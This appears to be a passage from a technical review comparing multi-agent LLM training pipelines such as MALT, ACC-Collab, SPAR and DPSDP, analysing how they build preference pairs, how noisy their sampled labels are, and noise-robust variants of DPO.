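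The account is only approximate. The ablation table has the generator alone at 54.00%, half a point above the GPT-4 figure for what should be the same stage. Motwani and colleagues also report similar increases from turn to turn on the other two benchmarks, but their ablations show a small drop from generator to critic on CommonsenseQA.

### A smaller model and a harder test

Training helped much more with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Base, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no instruction training. On GSM8K, the model scored 61.75% alone, and its best baseline with voting reached 65.00%. MALT scored 71.00% without voting and 74.50% with it. The 10.5-point improvement in a single pass through the pipeline is the paper's strongest evidence that the training itself works.

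However, most of that improvement may not need a pipeline. DPO on the generator alone gave 68.75%, 7 points above the untrained model. A base model has more to learn from such training than one that has already had preference training, and some of what it learns could be as simple as finishing a solution and stating the answer clearly.

Motwani and colleagues also tested their GSM8K-trained Llama models on GSM-Symbolic P1, which uses templates to generate variants of GSM8K problems with new names and numbers and an extra clause. MALT scored 84.75%, against 71.75% for a single call to the untrained model and 76.75% for the best baseline that used voting. The 8-point lead over that baseline is more than twice the lead on GSM8K. It suggests that MALT learned more than the wording of its training problems, though the new problems are still of the same kind.

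Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from the same series with 8.75 times as many parameters, scored 88.25% on this test. The paper presents MALT's similar score as a success for a small model. However, nine outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model take roughly as much computation per token as one output from a 70-billion-parameter model, so MALT and the larger model differ less in computation than in size.

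### What the tests leave out about the critic

None of these results measures how often the trained critic judges an answer correctly. The accuracy after the critic's turn doesn't show this, because a rise from 53.50% to 55.75% could mean that the critic corrected 2.25 answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it corrected 10 and spoiled 7.75. The paper's plots show that the whole pipeline corrects wrong answers much more often than it spoils right ones, but those changes include the refiner's work and the effect of voting.

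The critic was probably weak before training. *FreePRM* (2025) lists scores for the same Llama model on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The Llama model scored 10.9 out of 100 on GSM8K problems and 5.1 on MATH problems. Locating an error is harder than judging whether the final answer is right, so these scores don't measure how accurately the critic judged final answers.

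A later experiment isolates the verifier better than MALT's ablations do. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) kept an untrained Qwen3-8B generator fixed and changed only the verifier that guided its revisions. With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped rising. Training the verifier by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts helped only marginally. The paper's own training method did much better, and on the harder of two sets of science questions it raised accuracy about tenfold compared with using no verifier. Verifier training can therefore improve answers a great deal, but better verdicts alone may not be enough to improve the revisions.

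### How the scores compare with later training

MALT's figures are now out of date. By May 2025, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reported 95.4% on MATH500 for an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1, compared with 50.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nearly all of the gain came from SFT on long worked solutions from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. MALT had no such teacher, so this result shows how much a model of that size could learn, but is little evidence of how much it could have learned from an answer key.

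Reinforcement learning against an answer key is the closer comparison, and its results depend on the algorithm and the starting model. The GRPO algorithm gives every token of an answer the same credit. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) varied the credit from token to token, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way scored an average of 3.9 points higher than when trained with GRPO. In *ReMA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 67.48% to 81.80% on GSM8K. The same training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 86.05% to 84.53% on GSM8K and from 50.8% to 50.2% on MATH500. When the work was split between a model that plans and a model that carries out the plan, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 87.26% on GSM8K and 53.2% on MATH500.

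That small advantage for two roles disappeared with a stronger model. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) tested both approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across seven mathematics benchmarks. One model trained with GRPO averaged 55.08%, and the two-role ReMA system averaged 51.97%. The paper attributes the shortfall to "lazy" agents, meaning that one model learns to contribute almost nothing, for example by returning empty text or only summarising. A revised method that rewards each model's influence on the next step raised the two-role average to 58.43%, with 78.6% on MATH500 and 92.12% on GSM8K. *MARTI*, which presents a framework for training several models together, also reports that multi-agent systems outperform single-agent ones within the same inference budget after training converges.

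## How do other pipelines build their training pairs?

MALT gets no preference pairs from a question that its untrained models never solve. A pipeline can avoid this by putting the correct answer in the prompt while a model writes training examples. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to train two models that discuss a question over several rounds.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

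The two models are a critic and an *actor*. The actor both answers the question and revises its answer, so it does the work of MALT's generator and refiner. In each new round, it receives the question, its previous answer and the critique, then answers again. A discussion lasts five rounds, and only the last answer counts.

To build a pair, the pipeline takes an unfinished discussion and has a model write its next response in three versions. The *natural* response, *z*, comes from the ordinary prompt. One *guided* response, *z*⁺, comes from a prompt that names the correct answer as the one to support. Another, *z*⁻, comes from a prompt that names a wrong answer. The pipeline then simulates one more round several times from each version, and the share of correct answers is that version's estimated value, *V*. It keeps a pair only if the values differ by at least a threshold ε:

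$$(\text{better}, \text{worse}) = \begin{cases} (z^{+}, z) & \text{if } V(z^{+}) - V(z) \ge \varepsilon \\ (z, z^{-}) & \text{if } V(z) - V(z^{-}) \ge \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

If neither difference is large enough, the pipeline discards the example. The paper doesn't state the value of ε or the number of simulated rounds.

Suppose the actor has answered 3 cans to the question about Billy's sodas, and the natural critique calls this correct. A critic with the answer 2 in its prompt would look for a reason why 2 is right, and might count the 6 siblings. If the actor then reaches 2 in three of four simulated rounds, against none of four after the natural critique, the difference is 0.75. These numbers are invented. Since the difference exceeds an ε of 0.5, the guided critique becomes the preferred one in a training pair. MALT would have had a useful critique only if one had turned up by chance.

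ACC-Collab also differs from MALT in using the size of the gap between two values, not which side of 0.5 each one falls on.

The pipeline first trains the critic with DPO while the actor stays fixed. It then trains the actor on discussions with the trained critic, so the actor learns to respond to the critic it will work with. Further rounds can update each model in turn to suit the other. Estornell and colleagues tested one and two rounds.

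Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy of the best competing method, then of ACC-Collab after one round of training, then of ACC-Collab after two. The competing methods include debates among untrained models and several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 81.5 / 88.7 / 89.4 | 84.8 / 87.7 / 89.3 | 81.2 / 84.0 / 84.5 |
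| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 65.4 / 64.4 / 68.3 | 59.4 / 61.0 / 67.2 | 58.2 / 51.0 / 55.5 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 55.2 / 59.3 / 57.4 | 48.0 / 51.9 / 60.1 | 49.8 / 51.3 / 47.5 |
| SCIQ (science questions) | 93.2 / 95.2 / 94.8 | 87.1 / 90.2 / 90.5 | 91.4 / 91.8 / 90.9 |
| ARC (multiple-choice reasoning) | 87.9 / 88.1 / 86.9 | 83.4 / 84.3 / 85.6 | 85.1 / 85.2 / 84.9 |

One round beat the best competitor in 13 of the 15 cases, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point. The second round helped in nine cases and hurt in six. Estornell and colleagues recommend using held-out questions to decide when to stop. They trained and tested each team on the same benchmark, so the results don't show whether the skills carry over to other tasks.

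They also paired each trained model with an untrained partner. Averaged over the 15 cases, a debate among untrained models scored 71.9%, a trained critic with an untrained actor 74.2%, a trained actor with an untrained critic 75.1%, and the fully trained team 75.6%. Training the critic adds only about half a point once the actor is trained. Much of the gain probably comes from the actor getting better at the benchmark. On BoolQ, for example, the trained actor was already more accurate in the opening round, before it had read any critique.

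### Imitating text written with the answer in view

Guided responses are most attractive for hard questions because explaining why a known answer is right is usually easier than finding it. A model can therefore often write a useful critique for a problem it would rarely solve. Estornell and colleagues found that their untrained critics were too agreeable, and that training made them more willing to disagree and give details.

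The difficulty is that the critic won't have the answer when it is in use. Let *x* be the question, *a* the actor's answer, *c* the critique and *y* the correct answer. The guided examples come from the distribution *p*(*c* | *x*, *a*, *y*), but the trained critic has to write *c* from *x* and *a* alone. A perfect imitator of those examples would therefore follow

$$\pi(c \mid x, a) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, a)\, p(c \mid x, a, y)$$

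where *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) is the probability that *y* is correct, given only the question and the actor's answer. In effect, the imitator guesses an answer and then argues for it as firmly as if someone had supplied it. This works well if the guess is usually right. If it isn't, the critique sounds just as confident.

ACC-Collab goes beyond imitation because some of its pairs mark a natural response as better than one that argues for a wrong answer, which should discourage bad guesses. But Estornell and colleagues also add the SFT loss on the better output to the DPO loss, which strengthens the imitation. Their threshold doesn't remove the risk, because it tests whether a guided critique helped the actor, not whether the critic could have written it without the answer.

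The printed examples suggest that some of this happens. In one, the trained critic gives "two brief reasons why the correct answer is still (C) illusory correlation", as if it already knew the answer. In another, the actor wrongly chooses "a zygote", and the trained critic also calls it the correct answer and argues against two alternatives. These are a few selected cases, and the actor was wrong in all of them, so they can't show how often a trained critic attacks a correct answer.

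There is some evidence that invented reasoning is not widespread. GPT-4o rated the steps in up to 500 discussions per team that had ended correctly, and its ratings were higher after one round of training in 12 of the 15 cases. But the sample did not include discussions that ended wrongly, where misplaced confidence would do the most harm.

The worst result in the table, Gemma-2-2B on MMLU, is what one would expect from this risk. Gemma-2-2B is the smallest model and MMLU the broadest test of knowledge, so the model is least likely here to know the answer it has learned to defend. Most of the drop came from training the actor, which also trains on guided text. The trained actor scored 51.9% with an untrained critic, while the trained critic scored 56.6% with an untrained actor. However, both larger models improved on MMLU after two rounds. Estornell and colleagues don't report a version trained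 on natural responses alone, so neither the gains nor this loss can be attributed to the guidance. Guidance is probably safest on questions that the model could solve but usually doesn't, and riskiest where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

### Revising a failed response

A pipeline can also get a better output by revising a bad one until it passes. *SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for instructions such as writing a story that ends with a given sentence. Two independent samples might tell different stories, and DPO would then partly train the model to prefer one story over the other. A revision can keep the story and change only the ending, so the two outputs differ only in the part that was wrong.

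SPAR has an actor that writes responses and a refiner that judges and revises them. When the refiner finds a response that breaks the instruction, it writes several revisions, judges each one, and revises the failures again until one passes. This search forms a tree with the failed response at its root. DPO trains the actor to prefer the successful revision to the original, and SFT trains the refiner on successful revisions and sound judgements. There is no answer key, so the labels come from a majority vote over several of the refiner's own judgements. The pipeline repeats three times, with new responses each time.

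Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 77.9% to 81.8% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. An initial round of SFT on a stronger model's responses accounts for only 0.1 points of that gain. Cheng and colleagues also tested their reasoning about pairs directly by training a model to write stories with a given first and last sentence. Training on pairs that kept the same story improved the model, while training on pairs with different stories made it worse. Critiques of the same answer can also differ in irrelevant ways, such as length and tone, so the finding may also apply to critics in mathematics, but SPAR doesn't test this.

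The refiner writes its revisions after seeing the failed response and a judgement of it, and the actor won't have either when it is used. But unlike a guided response in ACC-Collab, a revision contains no answer from outside the models. The weakness is in the labels. After three iterations, the refiner judged 90.5% of its revisions on a test set correct, while GPT-4o accepted only 79.0%.

### Testing the choices behind the pairs

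*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) stays closer to MALT and tests several choices that Motwani and colleagues did not. Its method, DPSDP, trains an actor and a critic for mathematics. For each problem, it samples one path consisting of an answer, a critique and a revision. It then draws eight alternatives at each of these three points and keeps at most one pair per point for DPO. It labels each first answer and revision by its own final answer, so a wrong first answer never counts as good, whereas in MALT it can. It labels each critique by a revision written after it.

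The models are trained on a single revision but can revise for many rounds, because each sees only the latest answer and, for the actor, the critique of it. With Ministral-8B, accuracy on MATH500 was 58.2% for the first answer and 63.2% for a majority vote over that answer and four revisions. Voting over five independent first answers gave 59.2%, so most of the gain came from revising. On GSM8K the two voting methods scored almost the same, at 89.1% and 88.9%. The first revision on MATH500 changed 7.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong.

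The other tests bear on how to make the pairs:

- **Branching:** Sampling eight complete paths per problem, instead of eight alternatives at each point of one path, lowered the voted MATH500 score from 63.2% to 61.6%. On GSM8K it made little difference.
- **Out-of-date values:** Like MALT, DPSDP values critiques with an untrained reviser. Yuan and Xie also trained the reviser first and used it to value the critiques. With Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller dataset, this version scored 54.2% on MATH500, against 55.2% for the simpler one. The gap is only five problems, but there is no sign that fresher values helped.
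- **Written feedback:** A scoring verifier that only triggered a fixed message, telling the actor that its solution seemed right or contained an error, reached 62.0% on MATH500 and 90.4% on GSM8K. The written critiques reached 63.2% and 89.1%. With Llama, they were worth 2.2 points on MATH500 and again lost on GSM8K.

The last result raises a concern about pipelines that put most of their effort into the text of critiques. On easy problems, a critic may do more harm by commenting on correct work than good by explaining errors. Yuan and Xie suspect that this kind of overthinking occurs.

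DPSDP depends on larger models as well as an answer key. Before DPO, its models learned to imitate the larger models' critiques and revisions from a dataset of 381,000 examples. Without this stage, Ministral's voted score on MATH500 was only 53.8%, although its GSM8K score was higher, at 90.8%.

### Pairs of reasoning steps

Preference pairs can train a scoring verifier too. In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) build a tree in which each node is one step of a solution. A language model proposes several next steps, then completes the solution eight times from each. A step's value is the share of its completions that reach the correct answer, and the search continues from the step with the highest value.

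Two sibling steps form a pair if their values differ by at least 0.375, or three completions out of eight. Each pair includes a successful completion from the better step and a failed one from the worse step. The verifier learns to score the better path higher at each step after the two diverge. The loss at each step is −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores for the better and worse paths. This has the same form as the DPO loss. He et al. got about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K problems, while MALT's largest sets had about 6,000 pairs.

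Raising the required gap improved the verifier at first, presumably because small gaps are often due to chance. Performance fell when the required gap reached 0.5, which He et al. attribute to losing comparisons between similar paths.

With 64 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, choosing the one scored highest by a verifier trained on preferences between steps gave 82.79% on GSM8K. Majority voting gave 67.55%, and a verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels for individual steps gave 74.91%. The comparison with voting favours the method, since the verifier started from a Mistral model with extra mathematical training that the generator lacked. When the generator had this training too, the lead over voting shrank from 15 points to 4, and the lead over the other step verifier shrank from 8 points to 0.6.

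### One model or several?

Yuan and Xie tested the argument that separate models can specialise by training one model as both actor and critic. The table shows accuracy after voting over five answers.

| Benchmark | Ministral-8B, one model | Ministral-8B, two models | Llama-3.1-8B, one model | Llama-3.1-8B, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 54.8 | 58.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 23.0 |
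| GSM8K | 90.4 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 54.9 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 58.0 |

Separate models did clearly better on MATH500. Yuan and Xie note that a single model has a slight advantage on easier problems, and suggest that practice at criticising may help it avoid errors in its own answers. But in these results, that advantage appears only with Ministral. Two models also have twice as many parameters to train as one, so their lead on MATH500 may come partly from capacity rather than specialisation.

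Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer stronger support for the idea that practice at judging helps with solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, they trained a single model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for judging whether its own answers were correct.

At each training step, the current model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems. A program labels the answers by checking them against the answer key, then discards malformed and overlong answers, along with every problem that has no correct answer. From the rest, it picks 128 answers to varied problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without this balance, a model could earn a high reward by always giving the more common verdict. The model then judges each answer eight times, and the GRPO algorithm rewards verdicts that match the labels. The comparison model also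 trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, but was rewarded for correct solutions.

Chen and colleagues used six mathematics benchmarks and Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes. The table gives average problem-solving accuracy and average solution length in tokens.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
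| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to judge solutions scored as well on average as models trained to solve problems, and their own solutions were much shorter. Some individual benchmark scores differed widely, though. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge scored 3.8 points higher than its counterpart on MATH500, but 5.6 points lower on the AMC competition problems and 6.4 points lower on AIME25, a harder competition.

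Matching ordinary training may also have required little transfer from judging to solving, because ordinary training itself may have helped only slightly. The main comparison leaves out the untrained models, but a separate test with voting includes the smallest one. On MATH500, that model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after ordinary training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

The benefit was much weaker in the other direction. When the models judged another model's solutions, training to judge raised their accuracy by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training to solve changed it by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. Training a good solver therefore doesn't reliably produce a good verifier.

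Alternating between the two rewards gave average solving accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, higher than training only to solve at every size. Combining them within each step gave lower accuracies of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. One model can evidently learn both tasks, but the training schedule affects how accurately it solves problems.

These results weaken the case for separate models but don't settle it. Chen and colleagues didn't train a separate verifier for comparison, and their model gave verdicts, not critiques that a refiner could use. If the same transfer occurs with written critiques, using separate models loses that benefit, because training the critic doesn't improve the generator. On hard problems with several rounds of revision, the only direct comparison here still favours separate models.

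The table below sets these methods beside MALT. "Fixed" means that the pipeline collects its data once, before the training that uses it.

| Method | Roles | Source of samples | Source of labels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | generator, critic, refiner | the untrained models | answer key, averaged over revisions | fixed |
| ACC-Collab | actor, critic | the models, with and without a target answer in the prompt | answer key, averaged over simulated rounds | new for each training stage |
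| SPAR | actor, refiner | the actor's failures and the refiner's revisions | majority vote of the refiner's judgements | new in each of three iterations |
| DPSDP | actor, critic | the models after imitating larger ones | answer key | fixed |
| Tree-based step preferences | scoring verifier | steps and completions from a language model | answer key, averaged over eight completions | fixed |
| Learning to self-verify | one model that solves and judges | the current model | answer key, applied to the answer being judged | new at every training step |

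## How reliable is a label computed from a few samples?

Most of these pipelines estimate a value by sampling a few continuations and counting the correct ones. MALT uses three revisions per critique, so a poor critique can get a good label by chance, or a good critique a bad one, even if the answer key has no mistakes. The refiner's labels don't have this problem, because the program checks each revision directly.

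Let *p* be a critique's true value, the share of revisions that would be correct if the refiner wrote a very large number of them. MALT labels the critique good if at least two of its three revisions are correct. If the revisions are independent draws, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{good}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For a critique with a true value of 0.4, this gives 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352, and for one with a true value of 0.6, 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. Each therefore gets the wrong label 35.2% of the time.

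Suppose these are two critiques of the same answer. They form a correctly ordered pair with probability 0.648 × 0.648 = 0.420, and a reversed pair with probability 0.352 × 0.352 = 0.124. Otherwise they get the same label and form no pair. So about 23% of the pairs that form (0.124 / 0.544) are reversed.

Two equally good critiques can also form a pair. If both have a true value of 0.6, they get different labels with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or 45.6%. Either one is then equally likely to be marked as preferred, and DPO trains the critic to favour incidental features of that text, such as its length or tone.

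These figures depend heavily on the critiques' true values. A pair formed from critiques with true values of 0.9 and 0.1 is reversed in less than 0.1% of cases, compared with 35% for true values of 0.55 and 0.45. The earlier estimates for MATH suggest that most critiques are followed by revisions that all agree, which would put many true values near 0 or 1, where wrong labels are rare.

However, the pairs come only from siblings with different labels, so wrong labels are more common in the pairs than among the critiques as a whole. Suppose that half of the 22,500 answers in the MATH trees had three critiques each, all with a true value of 0.95. Such a critique gets a bad label only 0.7% of the time, but these answers would still produce about 490 pairs in which both critiques are equally good. That would be about 8% to 25% of the 2,000 to 6,000 pairs that Motwani and colleagues collected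 for each model and benchmark. The actual share is unknown because they didn't resample any critiques to check their labels.

### How the errors shrink with more revisions

The table shows what happens if the refiner writes more revisions of each critiqued answer, while the tree keeps its three answers and nine critiques.

| Revisions per critique | Value 0.4 labelled good | Value 0.6 labelled good | Reversed, among pairs of 0.4 and 0.6 | Chance that two critiques of value 0.6 form a pair | Outputs per question |
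|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 39 |
| 8 | 17.4% | 59.4% | 12.6% | 48.2% | 84 |
| 32 | 9.2% | 83.5% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 300 |
| 185 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.001% | 0.6% | 1,677 |

The better critique is less likely to get a good label with eight revisions than with three, because four correct revisions out of eight give a value of exactly 0.5, which MALT labels bad. An odd number of revisions avoids ties. With nine, the better critique gets a good label 73.3% of the time.

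The figure of 185 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent samples is far from its true value. For *m* samples that are each 0 or 1, the chance of an error of *t* or more is at most 2exp(−2*mt*²). Setting this to 5% with *t* = 0.1 gives *m* = ln(40) / 0.02, or 184.4. With three samples, the same calculation gives an error margin of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 97 samples instead of 185.

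If two critiques both have a true value of exactly 0.5, more revisions don't help. With any odd number of revisions, the critiques get different labels half the time. This is a weakness of the threshold, which can turn a tiny difference between two estimates into a firm preference.

### Does MALT's proof guarantee an improvement?

Motwani and colleagues argue that training on their labels must raise the pipeline's expected accuracy. The argument works if the values are exact, because every output above the threshold then has a higher value than every output below it, so moving probability from the lower group to the higher one can't reduce the average. Suppose a critic is equally likely to write critiques with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.533. If training doubles the weight of the two above the threshold, the average becomes (1.6 + 1.2 + 0.2) / 5, or 0.6.

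The same holds for the generator and the refiner. A standard result in reinforcement learning says that changing all three models at once can't lower expected accuracy if every choice becomes at least as good on average under the old values. This is true for any threshold, so it isn't a reason to prefer 0.5. The result also assumes that a model's behaviour on one input can be changed without affecting its behaviour on others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that helps with one can hurt another.

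MALT has only estimated values, so the proof needs a limit on their error. Motwani and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the nine revisions below each answer and require it to hold for every answer in the dataset at once. For *M* questions, branching factor *n* and an allowed failure probability δ, the maximum error is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Mn/\delta)}{2n^2}}$$

The paper doesn't put numbers into this formula. For MATH, there are 7,500 training questions, *n* is 3, and 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. The logarithm is then ln(900,000), or about 13.7. Dividing by 18 and taking the square root gives a maximum error of about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

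An answer whose nine revisions were all correct could therefore have a true value of only 0.13. The maximum error would have to be below 0.5 to confirm even one good label, so the bound guarantees nothing about MALT's data. The paper works out the formula only for answers. For critiques, which have three revisions each and are three times as numerous, the same method gives a maximum error of 1.57, even though values only range from 0 to 1.

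Even 0.87 is too optimistic, because the nine revisions aren't independent. Each of the three critiques is used for three revisions, so if one critique misleads the refiner, all three of its revisions may fail. If the critique fully determined the result, nine revisions would carry only as much information as three. The paper assumes that revisions are independent only once the critique is fixed, but its bound counts all nine as independent samples of the answer's value. A valid bound could use the average for each critique, since these three averages are independent. This gives a maximum error of 1.51.

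Keeping the paper's assumption, a maximum error of 0.1 would require a branching factor of 29, or about 25,000 outputs per question.

The labels can still be useful when the bound is empty. Even with three revisions, the chance of a good label rises steadily with a critique's true value. Over enough questions, training should therefore favour better critiques on average. This expectation is reasonable, but weaker than the guarantee the proof was meant to provide.

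### Is DPO equivalent to optimal reinforcement learning here?

MALT's argument also includes the claim that DPO leads to the same policy as optimal reinforcement learning. This claim rests on a theorem in *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to use websites. *Agent Q* adapted the theorem from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), where the choices are steps in a solution.

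The theorem assumes that the preference between two outputs *a* and *b* is random, with a probability that depends on the difference in their values *Q*:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\bigl(Q(a) - Q(b)\bigr)$$

Under this assumption, the best policy for DPO multiplies each output's original probability by exp(*Q*/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Motwani and colleagues use their labels as the values, so *Q* is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Since σ(1) is 0.731, the theorem describes data in which the good output wins 73.1% of comparisons, whereas MALT's program always ranks the good output first.

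This changes DPO's optimum. With random preferences and β = 0.2, the theorem's policy multiplies the ratio of a good output's probability to a bad one's by e⁵, or about 148. If the good output always wins, the loss keeps falling as that ratio grows, so no finite ratio minimises it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimum then gives the losing output a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model.

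They also point out that this can happen by accident when data is scarce. If people really prefer one output 80% of the time, a few comparisons may all go the same way and make the preference look certain. MALT's program gives each pair only one order, so DPO treats a critique that won by one lucky revision the same as one that is clearly better.

In practice, training stops long before the optimum, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a common protection. But stopping early also means that the theorem doesn't describe the trained models. Even if its assumption held, the resulting policy would be optimal for MALT's coarse labels, not for the exact values behind them.

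DPO can work well without meeting the theorem's conditions. In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a simpler rule, which pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one cut off at its weakest step. Training on these pairs was as effective as SFT on eight times as much data, while training on ordinary pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions did not improve on SFT. The evidence that the choice of pairs matters this much is experimental.

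### How much harm do the errors do?

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how much wrong labels harm training by deliberately corrupting preference data. With fewer than 30% of the labels wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of the labels wrong, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

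These experiments concern general preferences, not critiques of mathematics, but they suggest that a reversal rate of 23% would weaken MALT's training without ruining it. Pairs of equally good critiques are more worrying because their order is random. If such pairs made up half of a dataset and 23% of the remaining pairs were reversed, about 36% of all pairs would be in the wrong order, counting half of the randomly ordered pairs as wrong.

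In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of reasoning steps. Adding the reference solutions to their search raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%. The trained model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 34.7% on MATH and from 80.7% to 81.8% on GSM8K. The reference solutions probably did more than remove random error, so these gains don't show how much extra sampling alone would help.

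### More samples or stricter pairs

Extra sampling is the most direct remedy, but it takes much more compute. With 32 revisions per critique, each question needs about 8 times as many outputs as in MALT. With 185, it needs 43 times as many, or 12.6 million outputs for MATH. Motwani and colleagues leave larger trees to future work, so their effect on MALT's accuracy is unknown. Extra samples also reduce only random error, so they don't help when the answer key accepts faulty reasoning, because it will do so in every sample.

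Setlur and colleagues reduced the randomness in another way, by estimating the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds. This chance is often close to 1, where estimates vary less, but the differences between outputs can shrink too. For example, if a single continuation succeeds with probability 0.6 from one output and 0.4 from another, the chances that at least one of five succeeds are 0.99 and 0.92. The gap falls from 0.2 to 0.07, and each estimate takes five samples instead of one.

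A pipeline can also keep only pairs whose estimated values differ by at least a set amount, as ACC-Collab and Agent Q do. This needs no extra samples but discards data. The table compares different rules on the same critiques as before.

| Revisions per critique | Rule for a pair | Chance that 0.4 and 0.6 form a pair | Reversed, among those pairs | Chance that two critiques of value 0.6 form a pair |
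|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one value above 0.5, one not | 54.4% | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| 3 | gap of at least 2/3 | 27.4% | 14.9% | 20.7% |
| 3 | gap of 1 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| 8 | gap of at least 3/8 | 34.8% | 5.5% | 20.0% |

With three revisions, a minimum gap of 2/3 removes half of these pairs and still leaves 15% of them reversed. MALT's datasets are already small, so the improvement may not justify losing that many pairs. Eight revisions with a gap of 3/8 look much better but require about twice as much sampling. He and colleagues also used a gap of 3/8 for reasoning steps.

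Agent Q also averages each action's success rate with a score from a language model that ranks the possible actions. This can separate two actions with equal success rates, but it introduces the ranking model's errors, the kind of error that using an answer key was meant to avoid.

### Versions of DPO for flipped labels

Instead of improving the labels, developers can change the loss to allow for errors. Let *f* be the *flip rate*, the share of pairs with the wrong order, and let ℓ(*z*) = −log σ(*z*) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with margin *z*. Reversing the pair changes the loss to ℓ(−*z*). Two variants combine these terms in opposite ways:

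$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-f)\,\ell(z) + f\,\ell(-z)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(z) - f\,\ell(-z)}{1-2f}$$

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − *f*. Its loss is lowest when the model gives the labelled order a probability of 1 − *f*, so the margin no longer grows without limit. With *f* = 0.269, conservative DPO would match the random preferences that the theorem assumes for MALT's pairs.

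Robust DPO comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. It subtracts the reversed loss in order to cancel the average effect of the flips. Suppose the true order has loss *L* and the reversed order has loss *L*′. The data shows the true order with probability 1 − *f* and the reversed order with probability *f*, so the expected robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-f)\bigl[(1-f)L - fL'\bigr] + f\bigl[(1-f)L' - fL\bigr]}{1-2f} = \frac{(1-2f)L}{1-2f} = L$$

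This is the loss that clean data would have given, but the correction also magnifies the remaining randomness. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data. That is 3.4 times as many at a flip rate of 23%, and 25 times at 40%.

In one experiment, GPT-2 Large, a small language model, was trained to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, and the preference labels on 40% of the training pairs were flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for ordinary DPO on clean data. Robust DPO also did best on a dialogue task, where conservative DPO again came last of the three.

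*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found a similar weakness in conservative DPO. On a planning task with 20% of the labels flipped, conservative DPO won 71.7% of comparisons with a larger model's responses, while ordinary DPO won 81.5%.

A likely reason is that conservative DPO can discount the same errors twice. If a model sees many similar pairs and 40% of them are reversed, ordinary DPO already learns a preference of only 60%. Conservative DPO also weakens each label, which lowers the learned preference to 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Weakening the labels makes more sense when a model memorises individual pairs, which is a real risk with a few thousand pairs and up to ten epochs.

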